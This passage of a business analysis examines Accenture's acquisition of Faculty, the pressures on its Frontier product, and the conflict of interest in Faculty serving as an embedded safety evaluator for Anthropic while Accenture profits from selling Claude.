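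This is a remarkable amount of influence for a company of Faculty's size. Accenture said in March that it had more than 85,000 AI and data professionals, and Business Standard reported 110,000 in October, about 275 times Faculty's headcount. The increase over those seven months was roughly 60 times Faculty's headcount. Accenture plainly didn't need Faculty for its numbers, so it must have wanted the quality of the team, Warner's leadership, the product or some combination of these.

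Warner's position should help Frontier, because he has promoted it for years and can now argue for its budget among Accenture's leaders. But his new job covers the whole company's technology, so he has much less time for Frontier than when he ran only Faculty. And if Palantir or a custom system would serve a large client better, a good chief technology officer has to recommend that over Frontier.

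Engineers face a similar pull. Suppose one of Frontier's developers could bill a client £1,500 a day. Four weeks spent improving the simulation engine would cost Accenture £30,000 in lost fees, and the benefit might not arrive until the next year. A manager with a quarterly target will be tempted to put the developer on the client's project. If this happened often enough, Accenture would have a good consulting team but an ageing product. A protected development budget and regular releases that fill the gaps Gartner identified would help. Faculty did open Frontier's plug-in marketplace in April, soon after the closing, though it had probably begun work on it before then.

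### Anthropic's embedded evaluator

Faculty's safety specialists have taken on a prominent job unrelated to Frontier. In September 2026, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, chose Accenture's Faculty unit as an embedded evaluator, an outside team that examines a developer's work from within the company. Before Accenture bought it, Faculty had worked with Anthropic on model safety.

Accenture isn't independent of Anthropic, which it lists among the eight partners from which it expected its bookings to more than double in a year. If Faculty's evaluators found a serious problem that delayed a new Claude model, Accenture could lose some of that business. This could affect the evaluators even if nobody ordered them to stay quiet, because they would know which findings their employer would not welcome.

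The argument for placing evaluators inside Anthropic is that they can see what a more independent outsider can't, such as unreleased models and the details of how staff test them. Few organisations have the necessary skills and no commercial ties to the large AI developers. Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they inspect, but they work under professional rules and can be penalised for breaking them, so the comparison supports the arrangement only if similar protections exist. The evaluators would need the right to publish their findings without Anthropic's approval, and their pay and promotion should not depend on Accenture's sales of Claude. It would also help if a second evaluator without commercial ties to the large AI developers checked some of their work.
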